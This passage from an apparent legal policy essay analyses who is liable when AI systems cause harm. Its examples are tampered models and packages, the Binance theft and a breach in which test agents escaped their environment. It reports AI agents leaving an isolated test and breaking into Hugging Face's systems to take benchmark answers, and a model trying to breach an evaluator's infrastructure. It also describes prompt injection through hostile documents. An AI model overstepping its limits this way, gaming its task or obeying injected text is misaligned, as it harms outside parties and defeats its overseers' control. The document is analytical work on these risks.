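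The best check depends on when the tampering happened. If someone altered a copy after the provider published the model, the integrator can compare the copy's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file that changes if the file does, with the one the provider published. The comparison takes minutes, so an integrator that skips it is careless by almost any standard. The check works only if the published fingerprint comes from a source the attacker does not control.

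If the attacker altered the training data instead, the official model is compromised, so the fingerprints match. The provider is then best placed to catch the problem using the data checks that NIST recommends, though even a careful provider may miss a few hostile entries among billions.

Under negligence, whichever firm skipped a reasonable check is liable. If both took reasonable care, the patients recover nothing from either. Under the directive, the integrator is liable if the altered model made its assistant defective, even if it could not reasonably have found the tampering. If someone altered a copy outside the provider's control, the provider can argue that its own model was sound.

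### A tampered software package

A model needs ordinary software to load it, pass it documents and act on its answers. Much of this software comes in packages, ready-made code that developers download from public repositories. An attacker who alters a package may be able to control the whole system without touching the model.

An incident in September 2025 involved no AI but shows how such attacks work. Attackers sent a volunteer maintainer an email disguised as a message from npm, the main repository for JavaScript packages. It said the maintainer's account would be locked on 10 September unless they updated their login security, according to CryptoRank's *Is Binance customer data, assets at risk after major supply chain attack?*. The attackers took over the account and published malicious versions of widely used packages. By most accounts they stole very little cryptocurrency, but many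 companies had to check their systems.

In December, someone published a malicious version of the browser extension for Trust Wallet, a program for holding cryptocurrency, under the company's official brand. Users lost nearly $7 million, according to Rankiteo's *Binance Breach Incident Score*. The company released a clean version, and users were offered compensation.

In both cases the malicious code came through an official channel, so checking it against the official fingerprint would not have helped. An integrator can reduce this risk by locking the exact package versions it uses, scanning new ones and waiting a few days before adopting them, since other users often discover tampering quickly. But waiting leaves known flaws open for longer, so a sensible policy would delay routine updates and install urgent security fixes sooner.

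Under negligence, the integrator would be liable for the patients' injuries if it skipped such precautions and taking them would have stopped the attack. The volunteer maintainer would probably owe nothing, for the reasons that lead most reformers to exempt open-source developers. Under the directive, the integrator is liable if the package made its product defective.

Liability is harder to determine when an attacker hijacks an update, as in the Trust Wallet case. The manufacturer never approved the malicious version, so it could argue that the change was outside its control. But under the directive, its ability to supply updates also counts as control. The manufacturer probably remains liable for covered damage because it runs the channel that delivered the harmful code, though no court has decided this.

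### Hostile text

The extortionist could also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in a document that the assistant reads, such as a letter from a clinic. This doesn't require tampering with the model or its software.

The provider can train its model to resist such text, which benefits every customer. The integrator decides which documents the assistant reads and what it may do afterward. The home-care company may be the first to notice that a patient's schedule has changed for no medical reason.

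No filter reliably catches every hostile instruction, so the integrator should also limit the damage when one gets through. It could require a nurse's approval before the assistant removes a medicine, and record which document led to each change. Under negligence, an integrator that omitted these safeguards would usually bear most of the responsibility. Responsibility would shift toward the company if the company turned them off.

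A vulnerability-based statute is especially hard to apply here, even if its drafters agree that the weakness counts as a vulnerability. Under the Solarium Commission's 90-day deadline, the result depends on how a court counts vulnerabilities. If the vulnerability is the model's well-known tendency to follow hostile text, no patch removes it completely, so every vendor has missed the deadline. If each hostile phrase is a separate vulnerability, an attacker can keep changing the words, and the vendor may never miss the deadline.

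The table shows which firms would be liable for the patients' injuries. For the Solarium Commission's bill, it assumes that the patients count as "end users", which is uncertain because the home-care company, not the patients, licensed the assistant.

| Route | Negligence | Solarium Commission's bill | EU directive, if the assistant was defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered model or data | Whichever firm skipped a reasonable check | Integrator, if it left a known vulnerability unpatched | Integrator, and the provider if it supplied a defective model |
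| Tampered package | Usually the integrator, if careless | Integrator, if it left a known vulnerability unpatched | Integrator, and a commercial supplier of the defective package |
| Hostile text | Usually the integrator, if it set poor limits | Unclear | Integrator, and the provider if its model was defective |

### Check components before using them

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require manufacturers to check components from other suppliers, including free ones, from December 2027. According to the text republished by Springlex, manufacturers must "exercise due diligence" so that those components do not compromise the product's cybersecurity. The act excludes medical devices, which have their own rules, so it might not cover the medication assistant, but it is easier to apply to the translator's home assistant.

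Recital 34 suggests four checks, and the right level of care depends on the component's risk. The integrator can look for the CE marking, which is the maker's declaration that the component meets EU requirements. It can also review the component's history of security updates, search public databases for known vulnerabilities, or run further security tests. According to Sorena's summary of the European Commission's January 2026 guidance, these are examples rather than a mandatory checklist, and a component does not need the CE marking.

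The first three checks work better for ordinary packages than for models. A free model may have no CE marking and no security updates, and vulnerability databases are unlikely to list a hidden change that nobody has found. For a model from an unfamiliar source, the integrator must rely mostly on testing and on evidence of where the file came from.

The integrator must handle vulnerabilities in the whole product, including its components, throughout the support period. Under recital 34, if its checks reveal a flaw in a component, it should tell the component's maker, fix the flaw and share the fix where appropriate. Reporting the flaw and sharing the fix can also protect others who use the same component.

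The act's coverage is less clear when the model runs on another firm's servers. The act covers remote processing that the manufacturer, or someone acting for it, designed and developed, and that the product needs in order to work. Recital 12 excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. A general-purpose model that the integrator rents might therefore not count as part of the product under the act, although the integrator would still have to secure the product that connects to it.

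### What an inventory can show

The act also requires manufacturers to keep a software bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a product. It must cover at least the top-level components, which the product uses directly, but not necessarily the packages inside them. A similar inventory for AI could list the original model, its version, its training datasets and any later fine-tuning.

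An inventory is most useful once someone has discovered an attack. After the npm attack, a company with a complete inventory could have searched it for the malicious versions instead of asking each programming team what it had installed. In a lawsuit, the inventory can also show which model a firm used on the day of the harm and when the firm replaced it. If the inventory includes file fingerprints, investigators can tell whether the firm used the published file or an altered copy.

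But an inventory does not show whether someone has tampered with a component. A malicious package may have the right name and version, and a dataset's name does not show which entries an attacker changed. An inventory also does not list the letters and invoices that an assistant will read after its release. A court should treat a good inventory as evidence that a firm could respond quickly, but only as weak evidence that its components were safe.

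Public authorities can ask for these inventories to study which components Europe depends on. Under Recital 22, the authorities should share the results only in anonymous, aggregated form, so an injured customer is unlikely to find the relevant component in a public report and would have to ask a court to order disclosure.

### When the publisher of a free model cannot be found

Suppose the integrator downloaded the medication model free of charge from an account that has since disappeared. Nobody knows whether the account's owner altered the model or was another victim.

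In the European Union, the patients can sue the integrator without finding the publisher, because the Product Liability Directive's open-source exemption does not protect a manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product. The integrator can recover the money only from the attacker, if it can identify them.

Suing the repository that hosted the model is unlikely to help. The directive does not treat hosting free software on an open repository as supplying it to the market unless the hosting is part of a commercial activity. The Cyber Resilience Act takes a similar approach. A paid service that selects models and sells access to them would be easier to treat as a supplier.

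If the integrator has also gone bankrupt, the patients may have no one left to sue under the directive. Article 8 allows but does not require governments to compensate victims in such cases through national schemes, preferably without public money. The home-care company could be liable as a manufacturer if it had downloaded the model and built the assistant for its own use.

Under American negligence law, the integrator's liability would depend on whether it was careless to use the model. Choosing a model from an anonymous source for a medical product, when an identifiable provider offered a similar one, would be strong evidence of carelessness. But an integrator that investigated the source and tested the model thoroughly might owe nothing, leaving the patients with the loss.

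For injuries, the European rule is better because the integrator chose the model and saved the cost of a license, while the patients had no say. The rule may push small integrators toward large providers that can afford to reimburse them, but shared testing would reduce that pressure. The Cyber Resilience Act allows for voluntary security attestations of free software, which developers, users or integrators could pay for. If thoroughly examining a popular free model cost $100,000 (an invented figure), 500 integrators could split the bill for $200 each.

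### How far AI contributed to the Binance theft

The largest recent case involved a company's own AI tool. On 29 October 2026, thieves began taking about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. The main account of the attack comes from Binance, which has an interest in emphasizing the thieves' skill.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team clicked a malicious advertisement. Landymore (2026) explains in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* that the engineer was trying to install a popular AI coding tool but downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing software. The headline gives AI too much of the blame. Binance found the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the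 hackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.

In September, a fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to download a test assignment containing malicious code onto a work computer. According to *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026), the hackers used that computer on 20 October to reach an internal AI tool, and through it compromised the machines of two wallet engineers. One was the engineer from June, whose computer held a digital token that allowed its holder to deploy software. Nine days later, the hackers used credentials stolen from the other engineer's machine to run a malicious script. Five of Binance's internet-connected wallets then sent 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes.

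The AI tool therefore helped the hackers move from one computer to two more important ones. The published accounts do not explain how. The hackers may have misled a model with hostile text, or used access that the tool already had. It is also unclear whether they could have reached those machines without the tool. The security executive Ori Segal says of the other steps that "none of it required a model" in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. There is no public evidence that a defect in a supplied model caused the theft.

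### Divide the Binance loss

The answers to the questions that helped divide the medication assistant's losses mostly implicate Binance here. The known weaknesses were in its employees' computers, its internal tool and its credentials, all of which it controlled. After the theft, it rebuilt the AI tool and the tool's access controls. This suggests the controls needed work, though a company may rebuild a sound system after an attack as a precaution.

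Some precautions are easy to adopt. Segal recommends running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. He also suggests promising not to punish employees who report a suspicious job interview, since they may otherwise stay quiet to hide their job search. But Tyler Reguly of the security firm Fortra told Muncaster that developers' laptops are among the hardest machines to lock down without disrupting the developers' work.

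Binance also had good reason to expect an attack. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance* reported that the company had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026 and that experts had warned about fake job interviews for years. Under the reasoning in *Kline*, that knowledge would support a duty to take stronger precautions. Binance also dealt directly with the victims because it held their money. It has promised to cover all their losses.

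On the published facts, Binance should therefore bear almost all of the loss it cannot recover from the thieves. About $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). If Binance gets all of that back, it will still be short about $3.45 billion.

The division could change if investigators found that an outside vendor had supplied the AI tool with dangerously broad access on by default. Suppose a court divided fault among the firms alone, leaving out the thieves, and assigned that vendor 10 percent. The vendor would owe Binance $345 million under a negligence statute covering financial loss, but probably nothing under current American law or the EU directive.

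A $345 million bill could bankrupt the vendor over one badly chosen setting. Under the Solarium Commission's cap of 15 percent of annual revenue, a vendor with $100 million in revenue would owe at most $15 million, and Binance would bear the rest. That is reasonable here because Binance knew how much money the tool could put at risk and could have restricted the tool's access.

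## Cover outsiders harmed by an AI agent

Binance controlled the AI tool that the thieves used, and its customers had chosen to trust the company with their money. An AI agent can also harm an organisation that never bought or used it. Liability rules based on contracts give such an outsider nothing, however careless the agent's maker was.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached the systems behind its live service (Underhill, 2026, *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*). The attack turned out to come from OpenAI's testing of its own models' hacking ability.

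OpenAI wrote in its technical report that two models left an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI used only internally did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test the models' full capabilities. Nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face; they were trying to solve the test. They took answers to a hacking benchmark, data that Porcaro (2026) calls "fairly benign" in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*.

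OpenAI had some warning, since its report describes unexpected behavior by its agents in May and an outage they caused in early July. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws. Porcaro, citing Reuters, writes that OpenAI did not realize it was responsible until nearly a week after the breach, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

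Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and secure its systems. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, decided not to sue but asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the models did, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). The $100 million is not an estimate of the company's losses.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Like Hugging Face, the government had to deal with an intrusion by an agent it had not invited in. Any claim it brought at home would depend on Australian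 law.

### Why the main American hacking law fits badly

Hugging Face would struggle to win a negligence claim in most American states, because its losses are financial and the economic loss rule restricts such claims. Courts give two reasons for the rule. The first, that victims can negotiate protection in advance, does not apply to Hugging Face, which had no chance to negotiate over OpenAI's experiments. The second, the fear of unlimited liability to strangers, still applies.

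The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, looks more promising. It is mostly a criminal statute, but victims can also sue under it to recover the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring data. They usually have to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, but they don't need a contract with the hacker.

Intent is the obstacle to a criminal charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, prosecutors must prove that the defendant accessed a computer knowingly or intentionally, and knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorized. No person at OpenAI ordered or suggested the intrusion. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not bring a charge under the act as it stands.

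The CFAA also expressly bars civil claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. If Hugging Face argued that OpenAI had designed its agents or their test environment carelessly, OpenAI would cite that provision.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators on 30 September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident would produce something like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession.

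Comparing an AI agent to an employee supports civil liability better than criminal liability. An employer usually has to pay for wrongs its employees commit while doing their jobs, even if it never ordered them. OpenAI's agents broke in while working on a task OpenAI had given them, so it seems fair to treat OpenAI the same way. In a criminal case, a court can attribute to an employer the intent of an employee who hacks a competitor. But courts have not recognised intent in an AI agent, so under present law there may be none to attribute. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

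Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks companies can gain the missing knowledge from repeated incidents. The first company whose agents hacked someone could say it had no idea they would. Kajunju told Johnson that companies "can't say that anymore" after a second, third or fourth incident.

This reply is stronger for future incidents than for the Hugging Face breach. By October, every leading AI company knew that agents under test sometimes break into other people's systems. In July, OpenAI had the warnings in its own records but had missed some of them. A company that knows its agents might hack somebody may still not know that they are entering a particular system without permission. Running the agents anyway looks more like recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk. The CFAA punishes some reckless damage, but only after an intentional intrusion.

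### A lawsuit by a third party

On 29 September a New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the breach. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another and about 700 took part in the attack. The complaint also mentions the intrusions into Australian government websites and a May attack on RubyGems, which distributes software packages. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

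LASST is seeking a court order barring OpenAI, including its agents, from accessing computers without authorization, but it is not asking for damages. It argues that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law, but that law reserves private claims mainly for the owners of the computers involved. LASST therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant that has lost money ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice. LASST says it lost money because it had to divert staff and funds to deal with the hack. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, so this part of the case is plausible.

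The California hacking law also requires knowing conduct. LASST cites AB 316, which stops OpenAI from blaming its agents' autonomy, but LASST must still prove everything the hacking law requires, including knowledge. If LASST wins, the court will issue an order against OpenAI, but Hugging Face will receive nothing from the suit because it is not a party.

Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

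The uncertainty is awkward for the White House, which is relying on liability as an alternative to regulation, because the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only if someone can win one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the breach, "that is the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents" (Yildirim, *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). He and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules. On 29 September, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026), but a hacked company cannot sue over a moral commitment.

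### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Hawley and Murphy announced their bill on 1 October. It would amend the CFAA to cover hacking by AI agents, with separate rules for an agent's operator and its developer. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) sets out the main provisions in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*.

Under Hawley's plan, an operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. Roll Call describes this provision as liability for reckless deployment. A business that gave a scheduling agent access to its calendar, with no reason to expect trouble, would owe nothing if the agent broke into a supplier's server.

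A developer would be liable if it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so developers would be held to a stricter standard than operators. That makes sense for civil damages, because the developer can test a model's abilities and most of its customers cannot, but it is harsh as a criminal standard. Murphy says executives could go to prison, and under this standard a court could convict a developer that did not know what its agent could do but should have found out. Two days before the announcement, Hawley had said the plan would make developers liable for reckless design, which would be harder to prove than negligence.

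The bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general prosecute operators and developers, including for attempts and conspiracies. This would help victims who cannot afford a lawsuit, though a prosecution would not necessarily compensate them.

OpenAI was both developer and operator in the Hugging Face case. It was measuring the models' hacking ability, so it could hardly deny knowing they could hack. The dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. To allow a civil claim, the bill would also have to override the CFAA's bar on suits over negligently designed software, because a developer's failure to build in safeguards is very close to negligent design.

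### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm their agents cause even if the developers took reasonable care.

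This is strict liability, which Ohm also recommended to the Senate. A victim would have to show that the developer's agent caused the harm, but would not have to find out how OpenAI had configured its tests or whether a better monitoring system existed.

The two proposals differ on who pays when a developer has been careful. Suppose a developer tests an agent with every sensible safeguard, and the agent still finds a way into a hospital's billing system. The hospital bears the cost under the AI Agent Accountability Act, while the developer bears it under the CLAIM Act. Because the CLAIM Act targets developers, it does less about an operator that recklessly gives a well-made agent too much freedom.

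Neither proposal is law. Hawley and Murphy have introduced their bill, as Graham reported. Trahan published hers as a discussion draft, which invites comments before formal introduction. Both would have to start again after the current Congress ends in early January.

### The European gap for harm during testing

The EU's Product Liability Directive provides a defense for products never placed on the market or put into service. OpenAI had not released the research model that did most of the hacking, so it could use this defense if a similar test harmed a European.

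The directive defines putting into service as the first use *in the European Union* in the course of a commercial activity. A victim could reply that a company puts a model into service when the company itself starts using it, but a test on servers in California would not meet that definition, and a court might decide that testing a prototype is not yet commercial use.

Closing this gap would not have helped Hugging Face, because the directive does not compensate businesses. It would matter if an escaped agent shut down a hospital's equipment and injured a patient.

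A hacked European business can still sue under national rules on fault. French law allows such claims for purely financial loss, but Germany's general rule mostly does not. In either country, the business would have to prove that a foreign AI laboratory was at fault. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove in some cases.

The European Parliament debated the issue on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called withdrawing the directive "a big mistake" and asked for it to be reinstated. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that explicitly covers AI testing and development. She urged the Commission to stop scrapping rules to please President Trump, Stanciuc reported.

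Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right politician, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. She said Socialists and Greens calling for more regulation seemed to be living on "a completely different planet". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had also said repeatedly at a summit in Dublin that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents.

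Kokalari has a reasonable point about timing, since it is hard to judge rules before they apply. But the AI Act cannot do what the other side wants, because it lets regulators fine companies without giving victims a claim for damages. It also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers may argue about whether a closed test becomes a real-world one when the agents escape. The Commission may have to address that question soon because, according to Stanciuc, it is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents.

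The disagreement only partly follows party lines. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Jahangir that several members of Parliament see gaps in the law when companies run experiments that harm others. He named Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, van Sparrentak, and Brando Benifei.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a liability framework since the breach. According to Stanciuc, citing Politico, it would apply to companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Because a model has that ability before anyone sells it, the framework could cover internal testing, which the directive does not. It would also spare most small developers. How much it would give victims depends on whether they must prove carelessness and whether it covers financial loss, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in both answers.

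### Near-privity and negligence

Suppose Hugging Face spent $3 million on its response, and its users lost $20 million in delayed work because the site was down. Both figures are invented.

Musser's near-privity rule, which limits claims for financial loss to customers and a few people close to them, would not let Hugging Face recover its financial losses. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in this matter and did not rely on the test results, and OpenAI did not run the tests for Hugging Face's benefit. The rule sensibly limits who can sue when a product fails, but it works badly when the product attacks someone.

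A drafter could keep the near-privity requirement for ordinary failures and add an exception for the owner of any system that an agent enters without permission. Hugging Face could then recover its $3 million, but its users could not recover their $20 million. Liability under the exception would be limited because each claimant must own a system the agent entered. The drafter might also include people whose private records the agent copied, though in a case like Medicare's that could be a very large group.

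With that exception in place, Hugging Face would have a strong negligence claim, because OpenAI already had a precaution that it did not use here. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI can argue that it had to disable safeguards because blocking hacking makes it impossible to measure how well a model hacks, but a monitor that only alerts a person would not affect the measurement.

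Suppose monitoring every hacking test would cost $200,000 a year, and that without it there is a 5 percent chance each year of a breakout that costs outsiders $10 million. If monitoring would stop four in five breakouts, it would prevent $400,000 in expected losses a year. That is twice its cost, so leaving it out would be negligent under the Hand formula.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

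Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, would go further and treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity. American courts apply strict liability to such activities, including blasting with dynamite, which can injure bystanders even when everyone is careful. He thinks AI poses a similar danger to digital infrastructure, and that no precaution fully removes it. He also thinks a judge or jury should not have to decipher the latest research to decide what reasonable care was.

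He concedes that courts have traditionally reserved this doctrine for risks of physical harm. The Restatement also requires that the activity not be in common use, which rules out ordinary chatbots but probably not tests of a frontier model's hacking ability. A legislature could solve both problems by naming such tests in a statute.

The Hugging Face breach is a weaker example than Porcaro suggests when he calls it perfect. The case for strict liability rests on harm that remains after reasonable care, and OpenAI's own findings suggest that better monitoring would have caught the breach. Porcaro also mentions an incident at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. It is a better example because it shows that even specialists in testing cannot assume a model will stay within the test. During one of the institute's evaluations, a model tried to breach the institute's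 own infrastructure to find answers to an impossible task.

Strict liability does have an advantage over negligence, because it affects how often a company runs a dangerous test as well as how carefully. Suppose that after every reasonable precaution, each round of tests still carries a 1 percent chance of costing outsiders $10 million. The expected harm is $100,000 per round. A careful company that is liable only for negligence ignores that harm, so it will run a round worth only $60,000 to it. Under strict liability, it would cancel the round or find a safer way to run it.

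These tests protect the public by revealing dangerous abilities before release, and a company that must pay for every testing accident may test less. A law that covered only testing could therefore make the public less safe. The law should make the company equally liable for what its agents do after release, so that skipping the tests would expose it to larger claims later.

| Rule | Could Hugging Face recover its $3 million? |
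|---|---|
| Negligence in most states today | Probably not, because the loss is financial |
| Near-privity | No |
| Negligence with an exception for intrusions | Probably |
| CFAA today | Unlikely, because no person intended the intrusion |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Probably, if it overrides the bar on negligent-design claims |
| CLAIM Act | Yes, if it covers financial loss |
| Ultrahazardous activity | Uncertain without a new statute |
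| EU Product Liability Directive | No |

For agents that can hack, the best of these rules is strict liability to the owners of the systems they break into. The owners did nothing to invite the risk, and they cannot inspect the developer's tests. Limiting claims to direct victims keeps total liability manageable.

### Find the agent and the firms behind it

An outsider cannot sue until it knows whose agent broke in. Hugging Face did not know at first, and Australia waited about three months to find out. Ohm told senators that no law specifically requires AI companies to report when attackers compromise or exploit their most advanced models. On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI, told companies to report incidents and repair the harm, and said it would not tolerate delays. A statute should require companies to notify the owner of the affected system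 directly, and should start the time limit for a lawsuit only when the notice arrives.

The law should also require companies to keep records of what their agents did. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests AI models, told the same Senate hearing that developers should preserve an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. These records would help a victim show what caused the harm, although an agent's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acted.

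OpenAI built and ran the models, so there was only one firm to blame, but commercial agents will usually involve several firms. Suppose a travel company uses an agent to compare hotel prices. One firm trained the model, and another built the agent. The agent enters a hotel chain's private booking system, and the chain spends $400,000 on the cleanup.

Like the patients harmed by the medication assistant, the hotel chain chose none of these firms. It should be able to collect the full amount from any firm the law makes liable, and leave the firms to divide the cost. Porcaro similarly suggests that the company hosting a model and the company using it could be jointly liable. The travel company should end up paying most of the $400,000 if it told the agent to get the prices by any means necessary. If it asked only for published prices, the firms that built the model and the agent should pay.

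## Check who pays in the end

The hotel chain may collect its $400,000 from whichever firm is easiest to sue, but that firm will not necessarily bear the cost. A contract may pass the bill to another firm, or an insurer may pay it. If the firm is bankrupt, the hotel chain may get nothing. A drafter who looks only at the judgment can easily put the cost on a firm that could not have prevented the harm, or leave it with the victim.

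### What a model provider's standard terms do

Most integrators accept the model provider's standard contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern business use of its models, show how such contracts shift losses from one party to another.

Like most software vendors, Anthropic disclaims implied warranties. It supplies its services and their outputs "as is" and does not promise that they are accurate, complete or error-free. An integrator therefore can't claim breach of warranty just because the model misread a prescription.

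Anthropic's terms cap its liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap applies to negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract. The terms also exclude some types of loss entirely, including lost profits and lost data, so a customer with a large loss may recover less than the cap.

Anthropic gives its paying customers an indemnity and a duty to defend, but only against claims that its services or their outputs infringe someone's intellectual property. The duty to defend pays for the customer's lawyers, starting before anyone knows whether the claim is good, and the indemnity reimburses the customer for what the claimant wins. Neither covers bodily injury, data loss or a security failure. Anthropic also owes nothing to the extent that a claim arises from combining its model with other firms' technology, which nearly every integrator does.

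In return, the customer must defend and indemnify Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to the data it submits, or to uses that break Anthropic's rules. The cap does not apply to either side's indemnity.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, also limit the indemnity for outputs to intellectual property claims. They make customers responsible for what OpenAI's agents do on their behalf, and state that the services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's main services agreement requires a wider indemnity from customers than Anthropic does, because they must cover any third party's claim related to their own applications. But it is more generous in other ways. OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation, and its liability for gross negligence is not capped. If it breaks its security commitments,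 customers can also claim indirect losses, up to the cap.

Such terms seem to be common. National Law Review's *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (2025) cites a study in which 88 percent of AI vendors capped their liability and only 17 percent promised that their products complied with regulations. The article does not identify the study, so the figures are only a rough guide.

Large customers can negotiate better terms. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* describes contracts that keep a general cap for ordinary defects but set higher caps for particular risks, such as data protection breaches. The law firm suggests making the vendor responsible for how it produces and tests its work, and the customer responsible for the data it supplies and any human review it agreed to do. Vendors reply that unlimited liability makes no sense for a service with modest fees. They have a point, since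 a provider that earns $10,000 a month from an integrator cannot, for that fee, insure every patient the integrator's product might hurt.

### Apply a $120,000 cap to the medication assistant

Suppose a fault in the model caused the patients' $1.0 million in injuries, and the provider is again responsible for 70 percent, the integrator for 20 percent and the home-care company for 10 percent. The integrator's contract with the provider caps the provider's liability at the fees the integrator paid in the past year, which were $120,000. These figures are invented.

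In Europe, the patients can collect the full $1.0 million from the integrator. Without the cap, the integrator might then recover $700,000 from the provider and $100,000 from the home-care company. With the cap, the provider's payment would fall to $120,000, and the integrator would bear $780,000, almost four times its $200,000 share. The same can happen in an American state that keeps joint liability.

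In a state that divides liability by fault, the patients can sue the provider for its $700,000 share. The contract's cap does not bind them because they never signed it. But if the contract contains an indemnity as broad as OpenAI's, the provider will ask the integrator to reimburse it. The integrator could fight the demand, since American courts are often reluctant to make one firm pay for another's negligence unless the contract clearly requires it. If the integrator lost, it would pay $900,000 and the provider would pay nothing.

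A liability cap can also undo a reform that covers financial loss. Under the hypothetical negligence statute, the home-care company could claim $400,000 of its $2.0 million in financial losses from the integrator. If the integrator's contract capped liability at $120,000, the company would recover only that amount. A near-privity rule would probably stop it from suing the provider, so it would bear the remaining $1.88 million.

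### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines is testing whether a liability cap holds after a very large loss. It canceled about 7,000 flights after the CrowdStrike outage and claims more than $500 million in out-of-pocket losses, according to Security Management. Fortune (2024) reported that CrowdStrike put its liability at less than $10 million. If Delta proved its whole loss and the cap held, it would recover less than 2 percent of that loss.

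In October 2024, Delta Air Lines (2024) filed a complaint in a Georgia state court that included claims for breach of contract, computer trespass, fraud, strict product liability and gross negligence. The gross negligence claim matters most because proof of gross negligence or willful misconduct would override the cap, as TechTarget explained. In Georgia, gross negligence means failing to take even slight care. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer.

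Delta withdrew its claims for product liability and unfair business practices before the court ruled, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe rejected the part of the fraud claim based on statements made before the companies signed their June 2022 contract. She let Delta pursue claims for gross negligence and computer trespass, and a narrower fraud claim over a promise in the contract, Stempel reported. CrowdStrike's defense under the economic loss rule did not end the case at this stage.

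Press accounts differ on who won. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) emphasizes that much of the suit survived. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasizes what Delta lost and reads the ruling as a sign that the contract will limit any damages. It also notes that a Georgia judge can dismiss a claim at this stage only if it is certain to fail, so the ruling is weak evidence that Delta will win. The contract's cap on damages will probably matter more than the number of surviving claims, and whether it applies depends largely on what Delta can prove about CrowdStrike's testing.

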